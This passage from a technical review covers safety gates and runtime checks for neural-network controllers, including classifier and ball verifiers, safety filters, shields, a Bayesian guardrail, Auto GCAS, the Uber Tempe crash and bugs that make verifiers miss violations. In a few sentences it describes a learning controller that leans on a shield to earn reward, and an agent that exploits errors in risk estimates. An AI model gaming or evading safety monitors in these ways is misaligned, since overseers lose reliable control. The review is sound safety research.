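The first condition leaves a chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. The second rules out a gate that effectively stops accepting changes.

The theorem rests on a limit for each single step. Suppose the classifier looks at some features of each change, and let $P^+$ and $P^-$ be the distributions of those features for safe and unsafe changes. If $A$ is the set of features that it accepts, then

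$$\text{TPR} = \int_A \frac{dP^+}{dP^-}\,dP^- \;\le\; C\,\delta^{\beta}$$

for some constant $C$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The fraction in the integral is the Neyman–Pearson ratio. The inequality says that if this ratio isn't too large too often, a region with few unsafe changes cannot contain many safe ones. For the two bell curves with $\Delta = 2$, one valid choice is $C = e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $\beta = 1/2$. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the gate can then accept at most 7.4% of safe changes, and the exact figure from the table is 4%.

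Suppose the miss rate falls as $1/n^p$ with $p$ greater than 1, which keeps its sum finite. The acceptance rate is then at most a constant times $1/n^{p\beta}$. If $\beta$ can be close enough to 1 to make $p\beta$ greater than 1, the sum of the acceptance rates is also finite, so the second condition fails. Scrivens notes that the inequality is standard and the proof is short, and considers the contribution to be the two conditions and their consequences.

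The result doesn't cover every way of reducing the miss rate. If $\delta_n$ falls as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, its sum is still finite, but the argument no longer works. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. It does meet them for the bell curves, because its acceptance rate exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows faster than any power of $\ln n$. The acceptance rate therefore eventually stays above $1/n$, whose sum is infinite. The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), nevertheless describes the theorem as proof that no classifier can satisfy both conditions when the distributions overlap.

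Scrivens's limit for a finite number of steps is more useful, and it holds for every schedule. If the miss rates over $N$ steps may add up to at most $B$, the best a classifier can do is to spread them evenly, and for the bell curves its acceptance rates then add up to

$$N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

With $\Delta = 1$ and $B = 1$, this limit is only 87 over a million steps. Scrivens compares it with 500,000 for a sound verifier, assuming the verifier accepts half of all safe changes. The comparison depends on how well the features separate safe from unsafe changes. With $\Delta = 4$ and 10,000 steps, the classifier's limit is about 6,100, more than the 5,000 that Scrivens credits to the verifier.

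The theorem also assumes that the features overlap, so that any set of feature values containing no unsafe changes contains no safe ones either. This is plausible for a short summary of a controller, such as the average size of its parameters, because a safe and an unsafe controller can share a summary. But it cannot hold for a classifier that uses all the parameters. In Scrivens's model the parameters determine whether a controller is safe, so no safe controller has the same parameters as an unsafe one. The theorem therefore applies only to gates with incomplete information. A classifier that uses all the parameters may still fail, because it has to learn a complicated boundary from limited data.

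### Eighteen classifiers and a ball

In the main experiment, Scrivens used a small network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Each proposed change added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter, and about 19% of the changes to a safe controller left it safe. Eighteen classifiers, including support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, acted as gates, and none met the two conditions. One fixed network accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones, so it was hardly better than chance. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly and still accepted many unsafe changes.

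These results are evidence that the classifiers were poor, but they add little to the theorem. At least twelve of the eighteen used all 240 parameters, so the theorem's assumption does not hold for them. Most also used a fixed threshold. Any gate with a constant miss rate above zero fails the first condition, even if it misses only one unsafe change in a billion, because the sum grows without limit. None of the experiments ran a classifier on a schedule of falling miss rates, which is the case the theorem addresses.

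The alternative is a sound check that Scrivens calls a ball verifier. It starts from a controller $\theta_0$ that keeps at least a margin $m$ from every obstacle in a fixed set of test journeys. Suppose that changing the parameters by a distance $d$ never moves the robot's path by more than $L \cdot d$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The gate accepts a new controller $\theta$ if

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert < \frac{m}{L}$$

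The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot still avoids every obstacle on those journeys. With a margin of 0.326 and an $L$ of 44.57, the radius of the ball was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, and none of them were unsafe.

But it was tested on much smaller changes than the classifiers were. At their step size of 0.01, a typical change has a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the radius, and the ball accepted nothing. For the successful run, Scrivens reduced the step size to 0.00033, about a thirtieth, so that a typical change has a length of 0.005 and falls inside the ball. If the ball is sound, every change in that run was safe, and a gate that accepts everything would have had the same perfect score. The run shows that small changes to a safe controller are safe, but not that the ball can separate safe changes from unsafe ones. In 240 dimensions, random changes with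 the same step size nearly all have almost the same length, so the step size largely determines whether the ball accepts all of them or none.

At the larger step size, simulating each new controller in full worked better than using the ball. In a comparison over 200 steps, one gate that ran full simulations missed no violations, and its acceptance rates added up to 78. Scrivens reports that a full check takes 410 milliseconds, against 0.01 for the ball. At that rate, checking 500 changes takes less than four minutes of simulation. The ball's speed would matter more for a system that takes hours to test.

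The value of $L$ in the successful run was also an estimate. Scrivens changed the parameters in 300 directions, took the largest effect on the robot's path and multiplied it by 2.5. If an untested direction has an effect larger than this estimate, the ball is too big and can contain unsafe controllers. Scrivens also calculates constants that he presents as proven, which give much smaller balls. The radius shrinks from 0.026 to 0.002 for another controller with 240 parameters, and from 0.024 to 0.00003 for one with 17,408, so false alarms increase quickly with the size of the network.

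Scrivens chains balls together to get further than one ball allows. When the controller nears the edge of a ball, the gate tests it again in simulation and draws a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the gate had no misses in four of five runs, but in the fifth it accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. This would have been impossible with a correct margin and a correct $L$, so at least one of the estimates was wrong. In a typical run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm's performance improved, and the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005. The controller had moved towards the obstacles, where the gate could approve only small changes.

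Scrivens also applied the chained balls to the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, again with estimated constants. The safety test checked the model's responses to a set of adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, the gate accepted 158 of 200 training steps without running the test, and the model passed the test on the other 42. With 50 prompts, the gate accepted 151 steps without running the test, and the model failed on 20 of the other 49. At the end of that run the model scored 0.98, which Scrivens counts as unsafe. Yet the published radius is based on a margin of 1.0, as if the model could lose its entire score before becoming unsafe.

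## Checks that run while the controller acts

Checking a learned controller while the machine is moving is easier than checking it beforehand. The check only has to determine, several times a second, whether the action the controller has just proposed is acceptable from where the machine is now, rather than cover everything the controller might do. Engineers call this runtime assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on it. The drawback is that the machine has to respond to an alarm before anyone has time to find out whether it is false.

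### One control step

Suppose the corridor robot is driving straight at a wall. Its brakes can take 1 metre per second off its speed every second, and the fallback is to brake fully until the robot stands still. From a speed of $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so the fallback works at a distance $d$ from the wall if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2}$$

Let $C$ be the set of all states that satisfy this condition. Ten times a second, the robot goes through the following steps:

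1. The network proposes an acceleration.
2. The check calculates where the robot would be a tenth of a second later, and encloses all the possible states if the model or the sensors leave room for doubt.
3. If all of these states lie in $C$, the robot carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the robot brakes until the next step.

Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second. It could stop within 0.5 metres, so it is in $C$.

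| Proposed action | Speed after the step | Distance after the step | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.1 m/s | 0.495 m | 0.605 m | rejected |
| Keep the same speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | accepted |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s | 0.505 m | 0.405 m | accepted |

The proof that the robot never hits the wall is by induction. The robot starts in $C$. If it is in $C$ at some step and the check accepts the proposed action, the next state is also in $C$, because the check has enclosed every possible next state. If the check rejects the action, the robot brakes, and braking from a state in $C$ always leads to a state in $C$. The robot is therefore in $C$ at every step and can always stop in time.

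The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for a controller of any size and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. A map of a network's unsafe regions, by contrast, is valid only for that network. The proof does assume that the brakes work, that the enclosure contains the system's actual behavior, and that the check finishes before the next action is due.

A false alarm now makes the robot brake unnecessarily. One cause is slack in the enclosure. If the distance sensor may be wrong by five centimetres, the check has to assume that keeping speed could leave the robot only 0.45 metres from the wall, so it rejects that action even when the sensor is right. Another cause is a weak fallback. If the network is about to steer the robot into a side corridor just before the wall, the robot would be safe at a higher speed, but the check rejects that speed because braking alone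 would not stop the robot in time.

Even a low rate of false alarms leads to frequent interventions, because the check makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one command in a thousand, the robot brakes needlessly 36 times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several measures of this burden, including how long the fallback is in control, how far it changes the proposed command, and whether it acts only near the limit of safety.

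### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, the check switches completely from the learned controller to the fallback. It can switch when the next state would fall outside a safe set that engineers computed in advance. But such sets are hard to compute for complex machines, and are often much smaller than they could be. Alternatively, the check can simulate the fallback from the proposed next state at every step. It accepts the action if the simulated run avoids all unsafe states and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be safe, such as states in which the robot is standing still.

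A simulation that is too short causes false alarms. If the check simulates only half a second of braking, the robot can lose no more than 0.5 metres per second in that time, so any state with a higher speed fails the test, even in an empty corridor. A longer simulation removes these false alarms, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become more sensitive to noise.

Simulating the fallback also allows the use of an unverified one, even another neural network, because the check relies on an escape plan only after simulating it successfully. If the fallback fails to find a new plan at some step, the machine follows the rest of the last plan that passed, which the simulation has already shown ends somewhere safe.

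Engineers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. An *unlatched* system returns control as soon as the check accepts a proposed action again, while a *latched* one waits for a separate condition, such as the end of the manoeuvre. Suppose the robot is driving at 1 metre per second when a false alarm occurs. In an unlatched system, it may brake for a tenth of a second and then speed up again, losing about a hundredth of a second. If it has to come to a complete stop first, it loses a full second. With 36 false alarms an hour, the latched system loses 1% of the robot's time and the unlatched one 0.01%. But an unlatched system may switch back and forth rapidly near the limit, which is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out motors and brakes.

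### Changing the action as little as possible

A *safety filter* can adjust a proposed command instead of replacing it. Many filters use a barrier function $h$, here with a positive value inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one, subject to the condition

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more and more slowly. For many machines, finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

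Suppose the robot is heading for the pillar and the network sets its speed $u$ directly. The robot must stay half a metre away, so $h = d - 0.5$, and the condition becomes $u \le \gamma(d - 0.5)$. With $\gamma = 1$, the limit is 1.5 metres per second at two metres from the pillar and 0.5 at one metre. If the network outputs 0.8 at one metre, the filter reduces it to 0.5. Even if this is a false alarm, the robot slows down instead of stopping.

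A larger $\gamma$ leads to fewer interventions, but the robot then has to brake harder later. With $\gamma = 2$, the speed limit at one metre is 1 metre per second, so the filter leaves the network's 0.8 unchanged. But the filter would also allow 1.5 metres per second at 0.75 metres from the distance limit, where a robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 1.125 metres to stop. The filter would miss that violation because its model assumes the robot can change speed instantly. With $\gamma = 1$, the robot would have 1.5 metres to stop from that speed, which is enough.

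Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that avoids this problem by simulating a fallback that respects the aircraft's limits. They combine the pilot's command $u_{\text{des}}$ with the fallback's command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\, u_b$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the fallback's command is zero far from any limit, so the network has full control. It rises as the simulated escape gets closer to a limit, and the fallback has full control when it reaches 1. A mixture of two commands can be worse than either. If the network steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, half of each takes the robot straight into the pillar. The fallback must therefore get full control while it can still escape.

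Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted flight area every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The researchers believe this was the first use of barrier-function control on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft. The tests are good evidence that such a filter can work on a fast and complex machine, but 14 successes provide little information about rare failures. If the scenarios had been random samples, a filter that failed in 19% of them would still have had about a 5% chance of passing all 14. The filter supervised a human in these flights, although its designers also intend it for AI controllers.

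### Shields for controllers that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions and learns from the rewards that follow. A penalty for collisions discourages dangerous actions but does not prevent them, so a physical robot can still collide with things during training. Engineers can therefore use a *shield*, a runtime check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the controller learns.

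False alarms do more lasting harm during training. If the shield blocks a safe action every time, the controller never learns that the action would have been useful. An engineer who later improves the check may have to retrain the controller to benefit from it. The shield can also hide unsafe behaviour. A robot that speeds towards walls and relies on the shield to stop it may earn a high reward, then crash when someone removes the shield. Penalising each intervention would discourage this behaviour but also teach the robot to avoid safe actions that raise false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues say the best way to include runtime assurance in training is still an open research question.

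An early proposal for a robotic boat used a different kind of runtime check, which looks up known faults in a trained network. In *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021) trained networks to steer a small boat that monitors water quality. Each network received 15 laser distance measurements and the direction and distance of the target. The researchers wanted it to satisfy three properties, including going straight or turning right when an obstacle is close on the left.

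With interval bounds, they mapped the pieces of the input space where the network violated a property. The violations covered between 0% and 9.3% of the relevant inputs, depending on the property, the training method and the random starting weights. The boat could carry a list of these pieces and search it before every action. The search always took less than 0.09 seconds, within the boat's 0.1-second control cycle.

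However, the network produced about 60 actions per second, or one every 0.017 seconds, so searching for nearly 0.09 seconds before running the network could take too long. The search and the network can run at the same time, because the search needs only the network's input. Marchesini and colleagues measured the search time, but they did not report testing the check on the boat or say what the boat should do after an alarm. A list of faults shows that the network's chosen action is wrong, but unlike the induction for the braking robot, it does not prove that a safe alternative exists.

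### A guardrail when the risks are uncertain

All these checks need a model that covers the machine's real behaviour. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check for cases in which nobody knows which model is right. The check considers many theories of the world and calculates how probable each one is given the data so far. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

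Suppose the robot wants to take a fast turn, and there are three theories about the floor.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the turn causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| The floor is damp | 8% | 2% |
| The floor is icy | 2% | 60% |

The average crash risk, weighting each theory's estimate by the theory's probability, is 1.45%. A check that allows a risk of up to 5% would therefore accept the turn. But if the floor is icy, the true risk is 60%.

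The cautious guardrail uses the highest risk given by any theory that is still plausible, and blocks the action if that risk is above the limit. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, it keeps the dry and damp theories and accepts the turn. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it also keeps the icy theory and blocks the turn, which is a false alarm if the floor is dry.

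Bengio and colleagues prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta \cdot P(\text{true theory})$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guardrail never underestimates the risk, however long it runs. Here $P$ is the probability that the true theory had before any data came in. The limit can be very strict. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a thousand and the engineer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. The guardrail then has to take even very improbable theories seriously, and a single one of these is enough to block an action.

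A simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of probability and risk. For the fast turn, this is the icy theory, so the rule blocks the turn. The rule's guarantee holds only once there is enough data, and only if the observations are independent samples from a fixed source. A controller that changes its behaviour as it learns breaks the second condition.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward. Each action has ten features, and its average reward depends on the features that count in that game. The agent knows each action's features but not which ones count, so it starts with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally probable theories. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so an agent seeking high rewards tends to choose the actions most likely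 to cause harm. Each game lasts up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

With $\alpha$ close to zero, the cautious guardrail blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At settings in between, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simpler cautious rule also blocked too many actions. With a strict limit on the risk, the averaging guardrail had no explosions.

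These results don't show much benefit from the extra caution, but the game was unusually favourable to averaging. The researchers drew the true theory at random from the same 1,024 that the agent considered equally probable, so the average was a fair estimate of the risk. The cautious bound is meant for cases where the starting probabilities may be badly wrong, as long as they give the true theory some weight. Its guarantee is also restrictive. Each theory in the game starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001.

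A guardrail that has the true theory can still allow too much risk. When the researchers let it accept any action with a risk of up to 10%, many explosions occurred. Small risks add up over many actions. If each action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in a 25-round game is about 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action, which leads to more false alarms when the guardrail has only estimates of the risk.

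Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest letting the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. Another open problem is that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and other co-authors proposed a similar guardrail as one use for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing its own goals. The paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working guardrail.

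In the bandit game, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action, and the agent only loses some reward. An aircraft in flight can't stop when its guardrail rejects every action, so it still needs to be controlled.

### When the fallback can do harm

The induction for the braking robot assumes that braking is safe. Suppose instead that a car is on a busy road, where the planned action has a 0.01% chance of causing a collision and sudden braking has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally bad one from behind. If the check triggers braking because it cannot prove the planned action safe, it makes a collision ten times as likely. Let $p$ be the risk of the planned action and $q$ the risk of the fallback. If the possible accidents are equally bad, an intervention reduces the expected harm only if $p > q$. When the fallback is also risky, treating every unknown as an alarm can therefore increase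 the expected harm.

A proof that the fallback is safe in a model does not establish that it is safe in practice if the model leaves out a danger. If the model includes the obstacle ahead but not the car behind, braking will always appear safe. A fallback that protects against one danger can also cause another. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that responds to the most urgent threat first, so it may leave a permitted flying area to avoid hitting the ground.

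The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a good example of how designers deal with this risk. It monitors F-16 fighters, and if one is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. The US Air Force introduced it in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He didn't respond to automatic warnings or his instructor's radio calls, but Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

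Preventing collisions was only its third priority. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements were, in this order:

- do no harm
- do not interfere
- prevent collisions

The manoeuvre Auto GCAS uses to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground can itself be deadly. If a faulty sensor reports that the aircraft is upside down when it isn't, "pulling up" could send it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing if it detects a failure in a system it relies on. It also stays inactive during landing and mid-air refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that the system acts only when it is certain that there is a danger and that acting can help.

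The second priority keeps pilots from switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false "fly-up." That is only one person's prediction, but a system that is off can't prevent collisions. Suppose one version prevents 99% of collisions when it is running, but 30% of pilots switch it off because it interrupts them. It then prevents only about 69% overall. A version that prevents 95% and that no pilot switches off does better, even though it misses more violations while running.

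To find out which interventions pilots would consider unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. For each recovery, the researchers calculated how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. They concluded that a system that waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain would act later than an alert pilot, and so would not be a nuisance. At the speed the student's aircraft was falling in 2016, it would drop at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

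The system's record suggests that it protects pilots well, even though it gives collision prevention a low priority. Singletary and colleagues note that crashes in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground had been the leading cause of death in F-16s. FAA VAIL Project reports that, more than eight years after the system was introduced, no F-16 equipped with it had crashed this way.

This order of priorities suits an aircraft with a trained pilot, who usually flies safely without help. If Auto GCAS does nothing in an uncertain case, the pilot is still in control. Engineers can't assume that an unverified neural network will fly safely when a check does nothing. A network also won't lose trust in a check or switch it off, although its operators may. Avoiding harmful fallbacks is therefore just as important for learned controllers, but there is much less reason to rank avoiding interference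 above preventing collisions.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the system failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

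Uber's automated car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second before responding. During that second, the system was supposed to confirm the danger or find another path, or the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained. The car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, because the developers had reserved hard braking for collisions it could still prevent.

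At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in one second. Hard braking for that second would have cut its speed by about 15 miles per hour. The car had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving to avoid conflicts with its own driving system. The remaining fallback was the operator, who had been looking at her phone. The investigators concluded that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed to it.

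Auto GCAS also waits before it acts, but no later than the last moment at which its manoeuvre is predicted to work. Uber's delay was always one second, however close the danger was, and relied on a person who might not be paying attention. The developers wanted to limit false alarms because needless hard braking can cause accidents, but the delay also applied in emergencies that required immediate braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

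### Reducing the cost of an alarm

A better fallback reduces both the danger of an intervention and the number of false alarms. Suppose the braking robot is driving at 3 metres per second. It needs 4.5 metres to stop, but if it can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s², it can move half a metre sideways in one second while travelling only 3 metres forward. If there is free space beside the obstacle, a check that can choose either manoeuvre can wait until the last workable one is about to become impossible. It can accept any state from which at least one manoeuvre is safe.

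The F-16 needs only one manoeuvre because it can climb steeply. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn quickly, so FAA VAIL Project recommends at least three for them: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft evaluates nine. Hobbs and colleagues note that a short list of fixed manoeuvres is easier to verify, and easier for pilots to trust, than a new escape route for every emergency.

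Designers can also match the strength of the response to the danger. The filter on the VISTA takes over gradually, and a car can start braking gently while it is still identifying what is ahead. The passengers barely notice if the alarm is false, and the car has already lost some speed if it is correct. A gradual response would have helped with the problem that Uber's developers were trying to solve. Strong measures are still necessary, though. The student pilot in 2016 could not respond to any warning, and a strong response may come too late if the system first waits for a gentle one to fail.

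A third option is to set a separate limit for each type of error. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors must almost never close on a person but may reopen without reason more often. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires a complete ground collision avoidance system to meet both the "nuisance-free" and "do no harm" principles, and says most existing collision-avoidance methods did not consider them.

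Suppose a system aims to pull up a set time before the last possible moment, but its predictions have random errors that follow a bell curve. It fails to prevent a collision if it acts after the last moment, and it raises a nuisance alarm if it acts more than 1.5 seconds before that moment.

| Typical prediction error (standard deviation) | Planned time before the last moment | Acts too late | Acts too early |
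|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.25 s | 1.0 s | 0.003% | 2.3% |

If the designers limit missed collisions and nuisance alarms to 1% each, no timing meets both limits with a prediction error of 0.5 seconds. Acting earlier reduces missed collisions but causes more nuisance alarms. The designers have to reduce the prediction error to about 0.32 seconds, for example with better sensors or a more accurate terrain map. If they had limited only missed collisions, they could have met the target by making the system pull up earlier, but pilots might then have switched it off because of the nuisance alarms.

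## How a conservative check comes to miss violations

A proof that a verification method is sound applies to an algorithm that calculates with exact numbers on a mathematical model. In practice, engineers run a program that may contain bugs, on a computer that rounds its results, and rely on the verdict for a machine that never matches the model perfectly. Any of these differences can cause a method that should only raise false alarms to miss a violation. Engineers can't tell from a "safe" verdict alone whether this has happened.

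### Bugs in the verifier

A tool that reports a violation supplies an input, so anyone can easily expose a wrong report by running the network on that input. A wrong "safe" result provides no input to test, and VNN-COMP penalises it only if another tool finds the violation.

In the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, a complex type of network for images. No participant found a violation in any of its instances, and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported all of them as verified. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

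*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and offers a test that doesn't depend on other tools. It provides 26 small networks built with 206 known violations that the usual search methods do not find. A verifier that clears a region around one of these violations is certainly wrong. The table gives the number of wrong clearances, calculated from the percentages in the paper. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the transformers, so they were tested on only 186 of the violations.

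| Tool | Known violations | Wrongly cleared | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | average pooling |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | – |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | hyperbolic tangent, transformers |
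| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | – |

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its inputs and outputs the average of the numbers inside. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate their bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA. Its code treated the window as always moving by its own width, but in the benchmark's networks the window moved by a different distance.

Suppose a layer averages two neighbouring numbers and moves along by one each time. Its second output is the average of the second and third inputs, but a tool that assumes steps of two would use the third and fourth. If the second and third inputs can reach 1 and the fourth is always 0, the true output can reach 1, but the tool's upper bound is 0.5. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the bug with the help of the benchmark's test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the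 connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

No tool wrongly cleared a region on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, which are the closest to a typical controller. But the tools left most of those regions undecided, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. PyRAT, for example, found none of the 186 violations and cleared none of the regions around them, so a bug that appears only when it reaches a verdict would not have shown up.

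### Two tools instead of one

An engineer can guard against bugs in a verifier by running a second one and accepting only the regions that both clear, $C_1 \cap C_2$. This lowers coverage, whereas accepting every region cleared by at least one of two sound verifiers does not.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the tools on regions without planted violations. On networks with a single convolutional layer, α,β-CROWN cleared 45% of these regions when it split neurons, and PyRAT cleared 25%. An engineer who required both tools to agree would lose at least 44% of α,β-CROWN's clearances and would have to run both.

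A second tool can catch only the mistakes it does not share with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly cleared the same ten regions when they split neurons, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Before relying on two tools, an engineer needs to know which libraries and solvers they share.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Another safeguard is to have a separate program check the verifier's proof, as Wagner and colleagues considered for aviation tools. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, because it doesn't have to find the proof.

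The small steering network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows how this works. For offsets from 0 to 2, the first ReLU outputs $x$. Let $h$ be the output of the second, so that $y = x - h$. A ReLU never outputs less than its input, so $h$ is at least $x - 1$. If the motor tolerates a correction of up to 1.1, any violation would have to satisfy both of these inequalities:

$$x - h \le 1, \qquad -x + h \le -1.1$$

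Adding them gives $0 \le -0.1$, which is impossible, so there is no violation. The verifier only has to record "add the first line to the second", and the checker does the addition.

For a larger problem, the constraints form a system $Az \le b$, and the proof is a list of multipliers $\lambda$, one for each line. The checker confirms that

$$\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = 0, \qquad \lambda^\top b < 0$$

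which means that the weighted lines add up to an impossible statement. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that does this in exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, the checker also confirms that the cases cover everything and that each one has a valid proof.

A bug in the verifier now usually produces a proof with incorrect arithmetic. The checker rejects it, so a violation that would have been missed raises an alarm instead. But the arithmetic could still be correct when the inequalities misdescribe the network, for example if the verifier recorded the wrong inputs for a pooling layer. The checker therefore has to derive the inequalities from the network itself.

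Proofs can also become very large, partly because verifiers record many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes such results, reducing proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

Few tools can produce proofs so far. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the existing ones do not support abstraction, in which a verifier saves time by analysing a simplified network. The paper proposes a two-part proof that the simplified network is safe and that it over-approximates the original, but describes this as work in progress. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses the larger task of verifying whole machines with neural controllers,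 using programs that check each step of a proof.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs can miss a violation because computers round. The common double-precision format stores 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives a number halfway between two that the computer can store, and the computer rounds it back to $2^{53}$. The result of a longer sum then depends on the order of the additions:

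$$(2^{53}+1)+1 \;\to\; 2^{53}, \qquad 2^{53}+(1+1) \;\to\; 2^{53}+2$$

Suppose a network adds these three numbers and then subtracts $2^{53}$. The exact output is 2. If the property requires an output of at least 1, an exact calculation shows that the network satisfies it, but a robot that adds from left to right gets 0, which violates it.

The standard remedy is *outward rounding*. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact result.

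| Order of addition | Output on the robot | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| $(2^{53}+1)+1$, then subtract $2^{53}$ | 0 | $[0, 4]$ |
| $2^{53}+(1+1)$, then subtract $2^{53}$ | 2 | $[2, 2]$ |

Both intervals contain the exact output. But if the verifier uses the second order and the robot the first, the robot's output of 0 lies outside the verifier's interval. Outward rounding makes a check sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but the robot rounds as it computes, so its output can differ. Parallel hardware makes this difference harder to account for because it can change the order of additions from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found in *No Soundness in the Real World* that differences between verification and deployment could mislead every verifier they tested.

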